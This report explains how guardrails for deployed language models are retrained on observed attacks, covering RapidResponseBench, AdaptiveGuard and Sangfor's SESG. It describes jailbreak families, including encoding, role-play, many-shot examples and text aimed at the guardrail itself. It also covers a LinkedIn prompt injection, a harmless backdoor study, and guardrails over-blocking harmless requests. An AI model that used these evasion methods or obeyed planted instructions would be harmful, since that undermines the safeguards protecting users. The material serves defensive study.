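# Continuous learning and human feedback as a defence against evolving attacks on deployed language models

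## How a deployed model's defences learn from attacks

A deployed language model is one that the public or a company's customers can send requests to. Its developer usually trains it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, and often adds a guardrail, which is a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs, outputs or both and blocks what it classifies as harmful. People look for ways past both defences, and some succeed. Developers then collect the successful attacks and train the defences on them, much as operators of spam filters and malware scanners have long done. This cycle of finding a defence's failures, confirming them, updating the defence and releasing the update is a feedback loop.

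A system can get better at spotting attacks by learning from its own outputs and people's feedback on them, at least in the narrow sense that a classifier trained on an attack will usually catch that attack afterwards. It is much less clear whether the training helps against attacks that nobody has collected yet. A more basic difficulty is that the developer has to discover a failure before anyone can learn from it, and some kinds of attack are far easier to discover than others.

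### Three kinds of attack, and who sees the result

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its safeguards should block. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classes jailbreaks among the attacks in which the attacker is the system's own user. In a harmless example from January 2024, a customer named Beauchamp could not get news of a parcel from the delivery company DPD's chatbot. He asked it for a joke, then for a poem about the failings of automated customer service, and, as Reuters (2024) reported, encouraged it to swear, which it did. DPD blamed an error after a system update, so the safeguards may have been easy to get past. One post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. The person who saw the bad output was the one who had asked for it. Beauchamp had every reason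 to share it, but someone who has extracted weapons instructions from a model has no such reason to reveal what it produced.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a software developer who, tired of automated messages from recruiters, added a line to a LinkedIn profile telling any AI that read it to write in Old English and address the developer as "My Lord". At least one recruiter's message arrived in that style. The recruiter was the victim, and could have seen the output and complained about it. Old English is hard to overlook if anyone reads the message before it goes out. More serious injections can be subtle. NIST mentions summaries that suppress a source, which the user may never notice.

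A hidden trigger, or backdoor trigger, is a pattern, planted through training data, that makes a model behave harmfully when it appears in the input. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, built a harmless version by adding training documents in which a chosen phrase came just before random text. The trained models produced gibberish when the phrase appeared in their input and otherwise behaved normally. Until someone enters the phrase, the backdoor causes no bad output, so there is no sign of it in logs or user complaints.

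### The steps of the loop

Suppose customers discover that a parcel company's chatbot, which declines to swear when they ask plainly, will swear if the request comes in rhyme.

The company can learn from attacks only if it keeps records of them, and those records should include both the questions and the answers, because some attacks can't be recognised from the answers alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic guardrail that read inputs and outputs separately. Attackers had the model answer in riddles or innocent-sounding substitutes, so that the output meant nothing without the question. The developers then tried a classifier that reads each answer together with its question. Attackers hired to test the two systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old one and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. That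 is about half the rate, though two is a small number to base a rate on.

Next, the swearing has to be found in the records. A complaint may reveal it, as may a disagreement between two parts of the defence. The system in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) stores every prompt that its input check passed and its output check then caught. This doesn't depend on anyone reporting the problem, but it misses prompts that get past both checks. Another method is to look for traffic unlike anything in the training data. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, use this method in a guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs in production, where staff review any cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations.

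A person then confirms that the chatbot swore and that company policy forbids it, because unusual traffic often turns out to be noise, or customers talking about something new and harmless. *GuardrailAgent* skips this human check, which saves time but leaves nobody to stop a false entry. Ming and colleagues keep it because it makes the loop harder to poison. Each confirmed example is then labelled harmful or harmless, often with a category and a reason.

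A few rude rhymes are not enough to train on, so the developer generates many variants of them, a step known as proliferation. The new data must also include harmless rhymes, such as a customer asking in verse where their parcel is, or the guardrail will learn to block poetry. Sangfor's loop expands about 30 examples into about 4,000, half of them harmless.

The developer then updates the defence and tests it for regressions. Training on new material can cause forgetting, the loss of earlier competence, so the developer tests the new version on old attacks and ordinary requests as well as on rhymes, and releases it if it passes. At the company behind *Persona Guardrail* (2026), another production system, each version is a configuration change that colleagues review. These changes are separate from changes to the underlying software, so engineers can revise the policy often without putting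 the service at risk. Attackers can then probe the new version, and the loop starts over.

### Measuring a guardrail

Whether a new version passes depends on what the developer counts. Take an invented guardrail that has screened 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail catches: 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks: 18 out of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that really were harmful, 80 out of 98, or about 82%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

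F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is about 81 on a scale of 0 to 100. Ming and colleagues' rule is to release a version if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful result. If the guardrail lets 20 of 100 attacks through and the main model refuses 5 of those, the attack success rate is 15%. A developer can therefore lower this rate without changing the guardrail.

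F1 is a weak basis for comparing systems because it depends on how common attacks are in the test. If the invented guardrail faced 9,900 harmless requests instead of 900, it would wrongly block 198 of them, and its F1 would drop from 81 to 42 even though the guardrail had not changed. Real traffic is mostly harmless, so developers of production systems watch false positives closely. *Persona Guardrail* reports a false-block rate below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system alongside a month of live traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05% of all queries. The invented guardrail, at 2%, would block about forty times as many requests.

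In this report, adaptation time measures the speed of a defence's response, from a confirmed failure to an updated defence. It excludes the time before anyone discovers the failure and the time spent on release review, either of which can be longer.

### What the developer can change

A filter rule, such as a pattern that blocks certain wording, is the quickest defence to change. But Ming and colleagues point out that an attack in a new form matches none of the old rules.

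A more flexible option leaves the guardrail's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) alone and gives it a memory of written policies. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn users' reports of mistakes into general policies about what to allow or refuse, and the guardrail looks up the relevant ones before deciding. Because a single mistaken report could become a rule, *LiSA* counts the cases that support each general policy (s) and those that contradict it (c). It treats the policy's unknown accuracy as following a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, and acts on the policy only if a low quantile of that distribution clears a threshold. If no cases contradict the policy, the 5th percentile is only 0.22 with one supporting case and 0.87 with twenty. In deployments simulated on three benchmarks, with simulated user reports, F1 (averaged over the "allow" and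 "refuse" verdicts) rose from 81.8 without adaptation to 96.2 with it. Reports from live users may well be messier.

Retraining the guardrail's weights is a deeper change than either, and retraining the main model's weights is deeper still. Most developers would rather retrain the guardrail, largely because it is small. Processing one token, which is a word or piece of a word, takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. Training compute also grows in proportion to size, so a main model a hundred times larger needs about a hundred times as much compute to train on the same data. Sangfor's guardrail has 1.7 billion parameters and retrains in about six hours on eight graphics processors. Cunningham and colleagues use an even smaller classifier, a linear probe, which reads the main model's internal activations as it generates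 text. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token.

Updating a guardrail instead of the main model saves testing as well as computing. A guardrail only gives verdicts, so a few thousand labelled requests will show whether it still works. A main model also writes code, translates and gives advice, and changing its weights could damage any of these abilities. But if its weights are not changed, it will answer whatever the guardrail lets through as readily as before. NIST adds that detectors of this kind can themselves be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

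### Where the feedback comes from

Users see what the model did to them and have context that outsiders lack. But few report it, and Kim and colleagues expect those who do to disagree with one another, blame the wrong thing, or report a preference as a safety problem. Business customers can be more useful because they know their field. Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank that flags gambling requests its guardrail had let through.

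Rating an answer with a thumbs up or down takes less effort than filing a report, so a developer can expect more ratings than reports. But ratings record whether the user liked the answer, which can make them misleading in conversations that involve attacks. A user whose jailbreak succeeds is happy with the answer, and one who receives a proper refusal may well press the thumbs down.

Paid reviewers have no such stake and can read both sides of a conversation, but they see only a sample of conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 contains an attack and the reviewers read 1,000 random conversations a day, they will come across about one attack every ten days.

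With red teams (people whose job is to attack the system) and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report a weakness), developers can look for weaknesses without waiting for a real attack, and they get a full account of what worked. But these methods cannot show that no other attack would work. NIST warns that such evaluations may miss weaknesses open to people with more time, resources or luck, and this happened to Cunningham and colleagues. Participants in their bounty programme found no single jailbreak that could get one version of the system to answer every target question in as much detail as an unprotected model, but experts outside the programme did, with a good deal of effort and automated tools.

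Automated judges are language models that grade responses. Cunningham and colleagues use them to check each response against a list of criteria, and count a response as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer would. A judge can read far more than any team of people, but it can misread coded language, and it may share the guardrail's blind spots if the two are similar. None of these sources will reveal a hidden trigger unless somebody happens to enter the trigger phrase.

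The quality, volume and delay of feedback limit how useful it is for defence. Wrong labels can teach the system the wrong things. When Kim and colleagues randomly flipped a fifth of the reported labels, their system's final F1 fell from 96.2 to 91.7. A handful of reports may not show which feature of an attack made it work, or may not reach the developer at all. Delay matters because an attack keeps working until the developer releases the update.

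### Attacks already seen and attacks not yet seen

A rising score may mean that the defence now catches attacks of the kinds in its training data, including new examples of them, or that it has become better at catching kinds of attack that were never in the data. A developer who tests only on kinds of attack in the training data can't tell whether the defence has improved against other kinds.

Much therefore depends on how researchers choose the test. Kim and colleagues score their system on cases it never adapted to, but those cases come from the same benchmarks as the training cases, so the result concerns new instances of familiar problems. For part of their work, Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter split, testing on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers who contributed nothing to the training data, though two people can still find the same trick independently. Sangfor's record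 allows a more direct comparison, because Ming and colleagues scored each version on threats it had not yet trained on. On requests disguised in mathematical notation, F1 rose from 58 to 69 over five updates aimed at other threats, then to 97 after one update aimed at the disguise itself. Some of the earlier learning seems to have carried over, but most of the gain came from training on the attack itself.

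A defence that reliably catches known attacks is very useful against people who copy jailbreaks that others have posted. But an adaptive attacker, who changes method after seeing what the defence blocks, will drop known attacks as soon as they stop working. Only the defence's score on unseen attacks gives much indication of how well it will work against such an attacker.

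## Blocking a new jailbreak after a few examples

Much of the early work on jailbreaks aimed at a defence that would resist every attack from the day of its release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) were pessimistic about this aim, partly because attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours. A decade of research on a similar problem in computer vision, where small changes to an image fool a classifier, had also made little progress. They proposed that developers should expect some jailbreaks to succeed, watch for them, and use a handful of examples to block the whole family of attacks they came from. *Rapid Response* seems to have been the first paper to set out this approach for language models and measure how well it works.

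### Recognising a jailbreak after it has worked

Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a jailbroken answer after the user has received it, but not while the model is still writing it. This is plausible for many services, because a chatbot that shows its answer word by word has no time for a slow check, while a person reading the logs the next morning can take as long as necessary. In their experiment, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters judges afterwards whether an attack worked, and the guardrail that screens prompts beforehand has 8 billion parameters.

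They treat the judge's verdict as the truth, so their results leave out any jailbreak that the judge would miss. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested after-the-fact recognition more directly. Their monitor starts from answers that a moderation tool flags as harmful. A language model splits the prompt behind each answer into the disguise and the request inside it. The monitor then puts ten other harmful requests into the same disguise and sends them to a small test model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the prompt counts as a jailbreak. A single question that the model handled badly would usually not count, because it has no disguise to make the other requests work.

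The monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. On two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the dataset, it caught 79% and 51% of the successful prompts, while a detector that read only the prompts caught 14% and 10%. The assumption therefore holds up fairly well, since a developer who looks at outputs will find many new attacks that a prompt filter misses, though a substantial share will still go unnoticed. Piet and colleagues would use the monitor to select cases for human analysts to review, because flagging 1% of harmless traffic would produce too many false examples for automatic retraining.

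### The benchmark

Peng and colleagues' test, RapidResponseBench, uses three target models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct), each protected by Llama-Guard-2, an open guardrail from Meta that screens prompts before they reach the model. The jailbreaks come from six published families of attack. The researchers also made a variant of each family to imitate an attacker who modifies an old method to get past a new defence.

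| Attack family | What the altered variant changes |
|---|---|
| A language model rewrites a prompt until it works | Adds misspellings, stray characters and translated words |
| The request sits inside another task, such as completing a table | Uses a different kind of task |
| The prompt asks for a warning label in place of a refusal | Adds an instruction about how the answer should begin |
| The prompt contains many invented examples of harmful answers | Contains more of them |
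| A conversation moves towards a forbidden subject step by step | Puts the user's messages in code |
| The request is in code | Uses a different code |

The researchers ran the attacks on three non-overlapping sets of 100 harmful requests. They used one set for training examples, another to test the same form of each attack, and the third to test the variants, so a guardrail could not pass just by matching the subjects of its training examples. To measure the effect on ordinary users, they counted refusals on WildChat, a collection of real queries to ChatGPT with the inappropriate ones filtered out.

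The attack with many invented examples failed completely at first because Llama-Guard-2 blocked it. The researchers got it through by adding text addressed to the guardrail. Llama-Guard-2 is a language model and tends to follow instructions, including those in the prompts it is supposed to screen.

The defence then received a few successful examples of each family, or just one in the hardest case. That is very little to train on, so the researchers used proliferation, which means generating many similar jailbreaks from the examples. For each family, the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct made 1,000 attempts to write one, summarising the strategy in the example and then applying it to a different harmful request. Automated red teaming is usually used to find new kinds of attack, but these prompts were meant to stay close to the original. A classifier trained on all of them has a better chance of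 learning what they have in common.

### Five ways to use the examples

Peng and colleagues compared five updating methods, all of which use the observed examples, the generated variants and a stock of harmless queries.

Regular expressions are patterns that match particular strings of text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had up to five attempts to write a pattern for each jailbreak, revising it if it did not match the jailbreak or if it matched a harmless query. The system then blocked any prompt that matched a pattern.

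The embedding method turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a simple statistical classifier on those numbers. The few-shot method leaves the guardrail's weights unchanged, but gives the guardrail the five stored jailbreaks most similar to the incoming prompt before it classifies that prompt. The defence-prompt method instead works on the main model, by adding a reminder to the end of the user's prompt, such as a sentence about following ethical guidelines even in hypothetical cases.

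Fine-tuning the guardrail's weights worked best. The researchers trained Llama-Guard-2 on about 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless queries. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They then adjusted the score at which the guardrail blocks a prompt, so that the system refused as often on the training data as it had before the update. The comparison would mean little without this step, because any classifier catches more attacks if it blocks more prompts overall.

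With one example per family, fine-tuning cut the average attack success rate more than 240-fold on attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on the altered variants. A hypothetical starting rate of 48% would fall to about 0.2% for the former and about 3% for the latter.

Regular expressions also did well on the same attacks, with a reduction of more than 15-fold from one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants. A misspelling or a new code changes the text that the pattern has to match. Llama-Guard-2 could already classify many harmful requests before the update, so fine-tuning may only have had to teach it to recognise familiar content in a new form. The results for the other methods fit this explanation, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. The embedding classifier, which starts with no knowledge of what is harmful, also did much worse on the variants,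 while the few-shot method, which relies on Llama-Guard-2, held up better.

All five methods increased refusals of harmless queries, but fine-tuning increased them least. Peng and colleagues caution that fine-tuning's small increase may partly come from the guardrail, Llama-Guard-2, getting used to the kind of text in WildChat. The harmless training and test queries both came from WildChat, and Llama-Guard-2 had probably never trained on it before. A company with different customers could see more refusals.

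### What proliferation added

To measure how much the generated variants mattered, the researchers gave each method one observed example per family and varied the number of generation attempts from 0 to 1,000. With fine-tuning, the average attack success rate across the same attacks and the altered ones fell from 12% without proliferation to about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts. In the runs with fewer variants, they repeated the data until the training set was just as large, so the improvement came from having different examples rather than from longer training.

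Proliferation roughly halved the attack success rates against regular expressions and the embedding classifier. It hardly improved defence prompts, although they had done better than fine-tuning when no variants were used. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the number of variants, and a developer who can't generate many shouldn't assume that fine-tuning is the best choice.

The quality of the generating model mattered less than the number of variants. With fine-tuning, going from the weakest model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) cut the attack success rate by about 40%, though not steadily. Using a stronger model made little difference to the other methods.

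Many of the generated variants were also failures. In one case, the model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking how to make a bomb from household items, but it wrote a request for help building a device to warn the neighbourhood of an emergency. The size of the training set, about 1,000 generated prompts per family, suggests that the researchers kept such failures and labelled them as jailbreaks. Fine-tuning evidently worked despite some bad examples, but too many would teach a guardrail to block reasonable questions.

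### What an attacker could still do

RapidResponseBench tests only a fairly limited kind of attacker. The defence had seen at least one example from each of the six attack families, so the results don't show how well it would block a family it hadn't seen. The researchers also chose the variants themselves, and some of the changes are slight, such as using more invented examples. An adaptive attacker would keep changing method until something worked. One of the six attacks does rewrite its prompts after a failure, but the test used fixed sets of prompts, so the attack could not adapt them to the updated guardrail. Peng and colleagues accept that attackers who know how the defence learns may be able to exploit it, and they call for more research on this.

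Piet and colleagues used a dataset somewhat closer to real attacks, with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from ten months of 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. With weekly retraining, it missed 0.3% over the whole period, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Without retraining, it missed about 4%.

The retraining needed no new human labels. Each week the detector labelled the incoming prompts itself and trained on those labels, and it did as well as a detector trained on correct labels for every prompt. This worked only when the first detector was accurate enough, because later versions learn its mistakes. When the researchers supplied correct labels for the first week instead of the first month, the detector trained on its own labels caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared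 with 98.0% for a detector that was never retrained and 99.8% for one retrained on correct labels.

The way the dataset was built helps explain these very good numbers. The researchers made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing at random from only 76 prompts and combining each draw with a different harmful request, so the same disguises appeared repeatedly. The prompts came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to get around it. The detection rates of 14% and 10% on automated attacks show that this kind of retraining may help little when the attack method is really new.

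A developer could try to find new jailbreaks before real attackers do. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025), an automated attacker learns from its failed attempts while the defended model trains on the successful ones.

### When a quick response is enough

For Peng and colleagues, the usefulness of the approach depends not only on the updating method but also on the developer discovering a new jailbreak before malicious users can do much with it. Bug bounties and monitoring both help, and monitoring is particularly useful if most of the people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use much the same methods as malicious users. Harmless users can also help by publicising what they find, as a DPD customer did after making a chatbot swear.

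The developer also has to release the fix quickly, which takes testing and release procedures that can keep up with the training.

Finally, each individual failure has to be low-stakes. If 50 customers get the parcel company's chatbot to swear before an update stops the next 5,000, the company suffers some embarrassment, but the update prevents most of the possible harm. If a model gives one person workable instructions for a weapon, an update may stop the second person from getting them, but it can't take back the first answer. The loop needs a successful attack to learn from, and when one answer is enough to cause a disaster, that first attack may already have caused it.

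A low attack success rate is only a partial defence. If 1.3% of attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, an attacker would need about 77 attempts on average to succeed once, and would have a 73% chance of at least one success in 100. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer might close the account first. But a success rate that is acceptable for attacks that get a model to swear could be far too high for attacks that get it to help with weapons.

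A developer might still have time to respond to a dangerous case, for two reasons. Some harms may require long cooperation with a jailbroken model, so a developer who notices within days can interrupt the work. Attackers may also test a jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, before they use it for anything serious, and the developer could learn from the test. But neither circumstance is really under the developer's control, and a careful attacker who knows about the monitoring has good reason to skip the test.

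### Storing examples instead of retraining

The most direct follow-up to the benchmark is *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same data to test a different defence. The system stores jailbreaks, each paired with a suitable refusal. When a prompt comes in, it finds the most similar examples and places them before the prompt, so the main model has a few refusals to imitate. Covering a new attack means adding examples to the store, without changing the model's weights.

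Chen and colleagues tested this on two of the benchmark's families and on a translation attack, with 100 stored examples of each. Averaged over three open models, the attack success rate fell from 58.3% to 9.7% for requests inside another task, from 53.4% to 20.4% for requests for a warning label, and from 13.3% to zero for translation. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, still answered about a third of the warning-label attacks. These reductions look smaller than those from fine-tuning a guardrail, and they took more examples. However, Chen and colleagues don't compare the two methods directly, and the models differ.

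They argue that repeated fine-tuning costs too much, risks making the model forget what it has learned, and may have to be redone for every model. These are fair objections to retraining the main model, but they apply less to the method that did best on RapidResponseBench, which retrains only a separate guardrail that can protect several models. Retrieval also has drawbacks. In one test, it increased the time to answer a set of questions from 49 to 81 seconds, and the retrieval model used 29 gigabytes of graphics memory.

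### AdaptiveGuard and unfamiliar prompts

Both of these defences work only after somebody has found the new jailbreak. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that discovery. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator that had replaced a menu-based customer assistant with one built on a language model. In a preliminary test, an 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard blocked 72% of harmful requests in plain language, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when the requests were disguised in three different ways. The researchers reasoned that a disguise makes a prompt look odd, so a guardrail might detect the oddness even when it misses the harm.

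AdaptiveGuard is a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. The researchers trained it to classify about 19,000 plain-language prompts as safe or unsafe, and used another 17,000 jailbreaks to teach it to separate ordinary prompts from strange ones. To judge a new prompt x, the system averages the model's internal activations into a vector f(x). It then calculates how far this vector lies from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt:

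d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average vector for class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how the training vectors spread around their averages. The formula computes the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which ordinary prompts vary a lot. The system takes the smaller of the two distances and treats the new prompt as unfamiliar if that distance is larger than the corresponding distance for 99% of the training prompts.

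The researchers tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts, and it reached an F1 score of 96.1. Its precision of 96.8% implies it wrongly flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, traffic with ten jailbreaks for every 10,000 ordinary prompts would produce about 350 false alarms for nine or ten jailbreaks caught. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because a long jailbreak might stand out partly by its length. The researchers trained the detector only on plain-language prompts of under 100 characters, to match the questions that toll-road customers ask.

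Once the detector flags a prompt, AdaptiveGuard trains on it with LoRA, one prompt at a time, and each update takes 0.6 seconds. The guardrail needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, while LlamaGuard, trained in the same way, needed four. Attacks that used an encoding or a less common language took longer. All the training prompts in these experiments were jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. A deployed version would also collect false alarms, and if it learned to treat those as attacks, it would start blocking customers who merely write in an unusual way.

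Yang and colleagues report that AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on the 954 ordinary prompts stayed between 85 and 86 after the updates and never moved by more than 0.4 points during them. This is decent evidence that light retraining caused little forgetting. They also point out that LlamaGuard ended at only 80, but that comparison is weaker evidence about forgetting because AdaptiveGuard had originally trained on prompts from the same collection.

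A score of 80 is also worse than it sounds. If the unsafe prompts (640 of the 954) are the positive class, a guardrail that blocked every prompt would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%, which gives an F1 of 80. When the researchers retrained all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of using LoRA, it blocked every test jailbreak and scored 80.0 or 80.1 on the ordinary prompts, whichever attack it had learned. A guardrail that had come to block nearly everything would get roughly these scores, and F1 alone can't rule that out.

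In the main experiments, the researchers reset the model before each new attack, so it never had to retain what it had learned about earlier ones. They also ran a more realistic test, training a single model on all ten attacks in sequence. It blocked every test prompt for each attack, or 98% on average when they stopped training on an attack as soon as the model blocked 95% of it. The test doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the guardrail still blocks earlier attacks, because they scored each attack just after the model had trained on it. They scored the first attack, for example, before the model had learned the other nine. To measure forgetting, they would have had to retest the first attack on the final model and check how many harmless prompts that model blocked.

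Automatic discovery also misses some attacks. *Lattice* (2026) describes a system that looks for gaps in a set of specialised guardrails by running a general-purpose one beside them, so it can't detect an attack that the general-purpose one also misses. AdaptiveGuard relies on attacks looking unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on six new threats from Sangfor's traffic, its detector never flagged two of them, which read like ordinary text.

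## A production guardrail that retrains on its failures

A detector that searches for odd prompts misses false claims inside ordinary questions, because those questions don't look odd. Sangfor gives the example of asking whether hot pot restaurants in Chongqing have switched to Korean chilli paste, as if the Chinese city belonged to South Korea. Sangfor's guardrail has to block such claims because the company defines harm by the content rules of the country where the product runs. The company relies mostly on people to find the kinds of harm that the guardrail misses.

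Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated its guardrail mainly through a system it built around it called Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), which Ming and colleagues describe. The guardrail is a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open language model. It judges each conversation harmful or harmless, and gives a broad category of harm and a reason. Sangfor put the first version, v0, into production on 30 March 2026, after training it on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. The paper follows six later versions, v1 to v6, each of which responded to a threat that the version then in production had let through.

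In three of these threats, users disguised familiar harmful requests by rewriting them in classical Chinese, setting them inside role-play or expressing them in mathematical notation. The other three involved subjects missing from the training data: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous advice that reads like safety advice, and help with gambling.

### How failures come to light

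New disguises vary so much that Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection unreliable. Sangfor's blue team, the staff who defend the product, collects them from clients' reports, internal red-team exercises, research papers and security forums.

A new subject is harder to find because nothing about the wording stands out. Clients notice most of these gaps, as a bank did with gambling. To find subjects that no client has reported, SESG also measures how far each conversation lies in meaning from the training data. An embedding model turns a conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x), and the system compares this list with those of the k = 10 most similar training examples x′:

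s(x) = (1/k) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a conversation that closely resembles ten training examples scores near 0. SESG also scores each training example against the rest and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. Even if live traffic looked exactly like the training data, about 1% of it would exceed the threshold, so SESG groups the high-scoring conversations by similarity and sends only groups of at least 30 to the blue team for review. After each update, SESG recalculates the threshold with the new training data included, so that a subject it has learned no longer counts as new.

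This score could find subjects that AdaptiveGuard's detector misses, because a prompt can lie close to the average safe or unsafe prompt without resembling any single training example. But Ming and colleagues don't report how many threats the score found or how many groups were noise. The minimum of 30 also means that an attack used by only a few people won't reach the blue team this way. That may be acceptable for gambling advice, but the method would be poor at finding a single person who has extracted weapons instructions.

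### From 30 examples to 4,000

After the blue team confirms a failure, it writes a description of the threat to go with at least 30 examples. Under the gambling description, a request is harmful if it asks for coaching in betting or cheating, or encourages people to gamble. A request is harmless if it discusses gambling as a social problem, analyses it for regulators or fraud investigators, or discourages it. Every later step relies on this boundary, so a mistake in it could mislabel much of the training data.

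Three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1) then write about 4,000 examples. Using several models adds variety and helps when one refuses. For a new disguise, a model works out rewriting rules from the blue team's examples and applies them to plain requests drawn from over 100,000 that the team has already labelled. Each rewritten request can keep its original label, because a recipe, for example, is still harmless in classical Chinese. For a new subject such as gambling, the models imitate the examples directly, changing only the game or the way of asking.

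All the harmless examples in the gambling batch are near misses, legitimate requests that share the subject and much of the wording of the harmful ones. One of Sangfor's harmful examples is a question about which staking plan for a dice game is more scientific, while a harmless one is about how banks can use data analysis to prevent illegal flows of money. If the harmless half consisted of recipes and parcel enquiries, a guardrail could separate the two halves by subject alone, and it would learn to block everything about gambling, including requests from a bank's fraud investigators and from customers who wanted help to stop gambling.

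For disguises, SESG makes 20–30% of the harmless examples near misses, and the rest are ordinary requests in the new form. In the role-play round, training with these examples mainly reduced the blocking of harmless conversations. Before any update, the guardrail caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play in the test, but it also blocked 66.9% of the harmless role-play, or about 430 of 643 conversations. After its role-play training, it caught 97.7% of the harmful role-play and blocked 1.7% of the harmless role-play. Ming and colleagues did not train a version without near misses, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the near misses and how much from the ordinary harmless examples.

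A language model next checks the label on each example, using rules drawn from the blue team's description. It uses one set of rules to look for anti-gambling articles mislabelled as harmful, and another to look for betting guides that are written as neutral analysis and mislabelled as harmless. Ming and colleagues found that a model asked only whether these two kinds of text were harmful tended to flag both or pass both. SESG sends examples that fail the check back for rewriting. For disguises, it also checks that the batch covers all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm, which include terrorism, pornography and damaging the country's reputation.

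### Training on the guardrail's own mistakes

To choose which of the passing examples to train on, SESG first has the deployed guardrail classify each one eight times, with some randomness in the answers. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones. It keeps one easy example for every four hard ones in the class where the guardrail does worse (harmful requests, in the gambling round), and one for every two in the other class.

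Of the 4,000 gambling examples, 2,080 were hard. The sizes of the training sets imply that about 1,520 of these were harmful and 560 harmless. More were harmful because the guardrail's main fault was letting gambling requests through. Adding the easy examples brought the total to 2,740. Ming and colleagues compared this selection with others on a test set of 357 harmful and 399 harmless conversations.

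| Gambling examples used in training | Number | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (v0) | 0 | 42.58% | 17.79% | 52.42 |
| All | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |
| Hard ones only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| Hard ones, with more easy ones on the weaker side | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
| Hard ones, with more easy ones on the stronger side (SESG's method) | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |

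The v0 guardrail caught 152 of the 357 harmful conversations and wrongly blocked 71 of the 399 harmless ones. After the update, it caught 353 and wrongly blocked 6.

When Ming and colleagues trained on hard examples alone, F1 was about 7 points lower than with the full batch for gambling, and 9 points lower for role-play. This is a warning for anyone building a feedback loop, because the system's mistakes are the obvious data to train on. Most of the hard gambling examples were harmful, so a guardrail trained only on them probably learned to block too much.

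The case for choosing examples this way instead of using them all is weaker. On gambling, the guardrail trained on SESG's selection caught 7 more harmful conversations than the one trained on the full batch, and wrongly blocked 2 fewer. On role-play, training on the full batch worked just as well, with an F1 of 98.46 against 98.44. SESG's method does save training data. It kept 50–70% of each batch, and because every later version trains on the retained examples again, the saving recurs.

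### Retraining and release

Each round trains a new model from the Qwen3 base on the data retained from all rounds so far. A formula in Ming and colleagues' overview starts from the deployed guardrail, but their detailed description of training and their experimental settings both start from the base model. Restarting from the base discards the weight changes from a bad round, and including the old data protects against forgetting.

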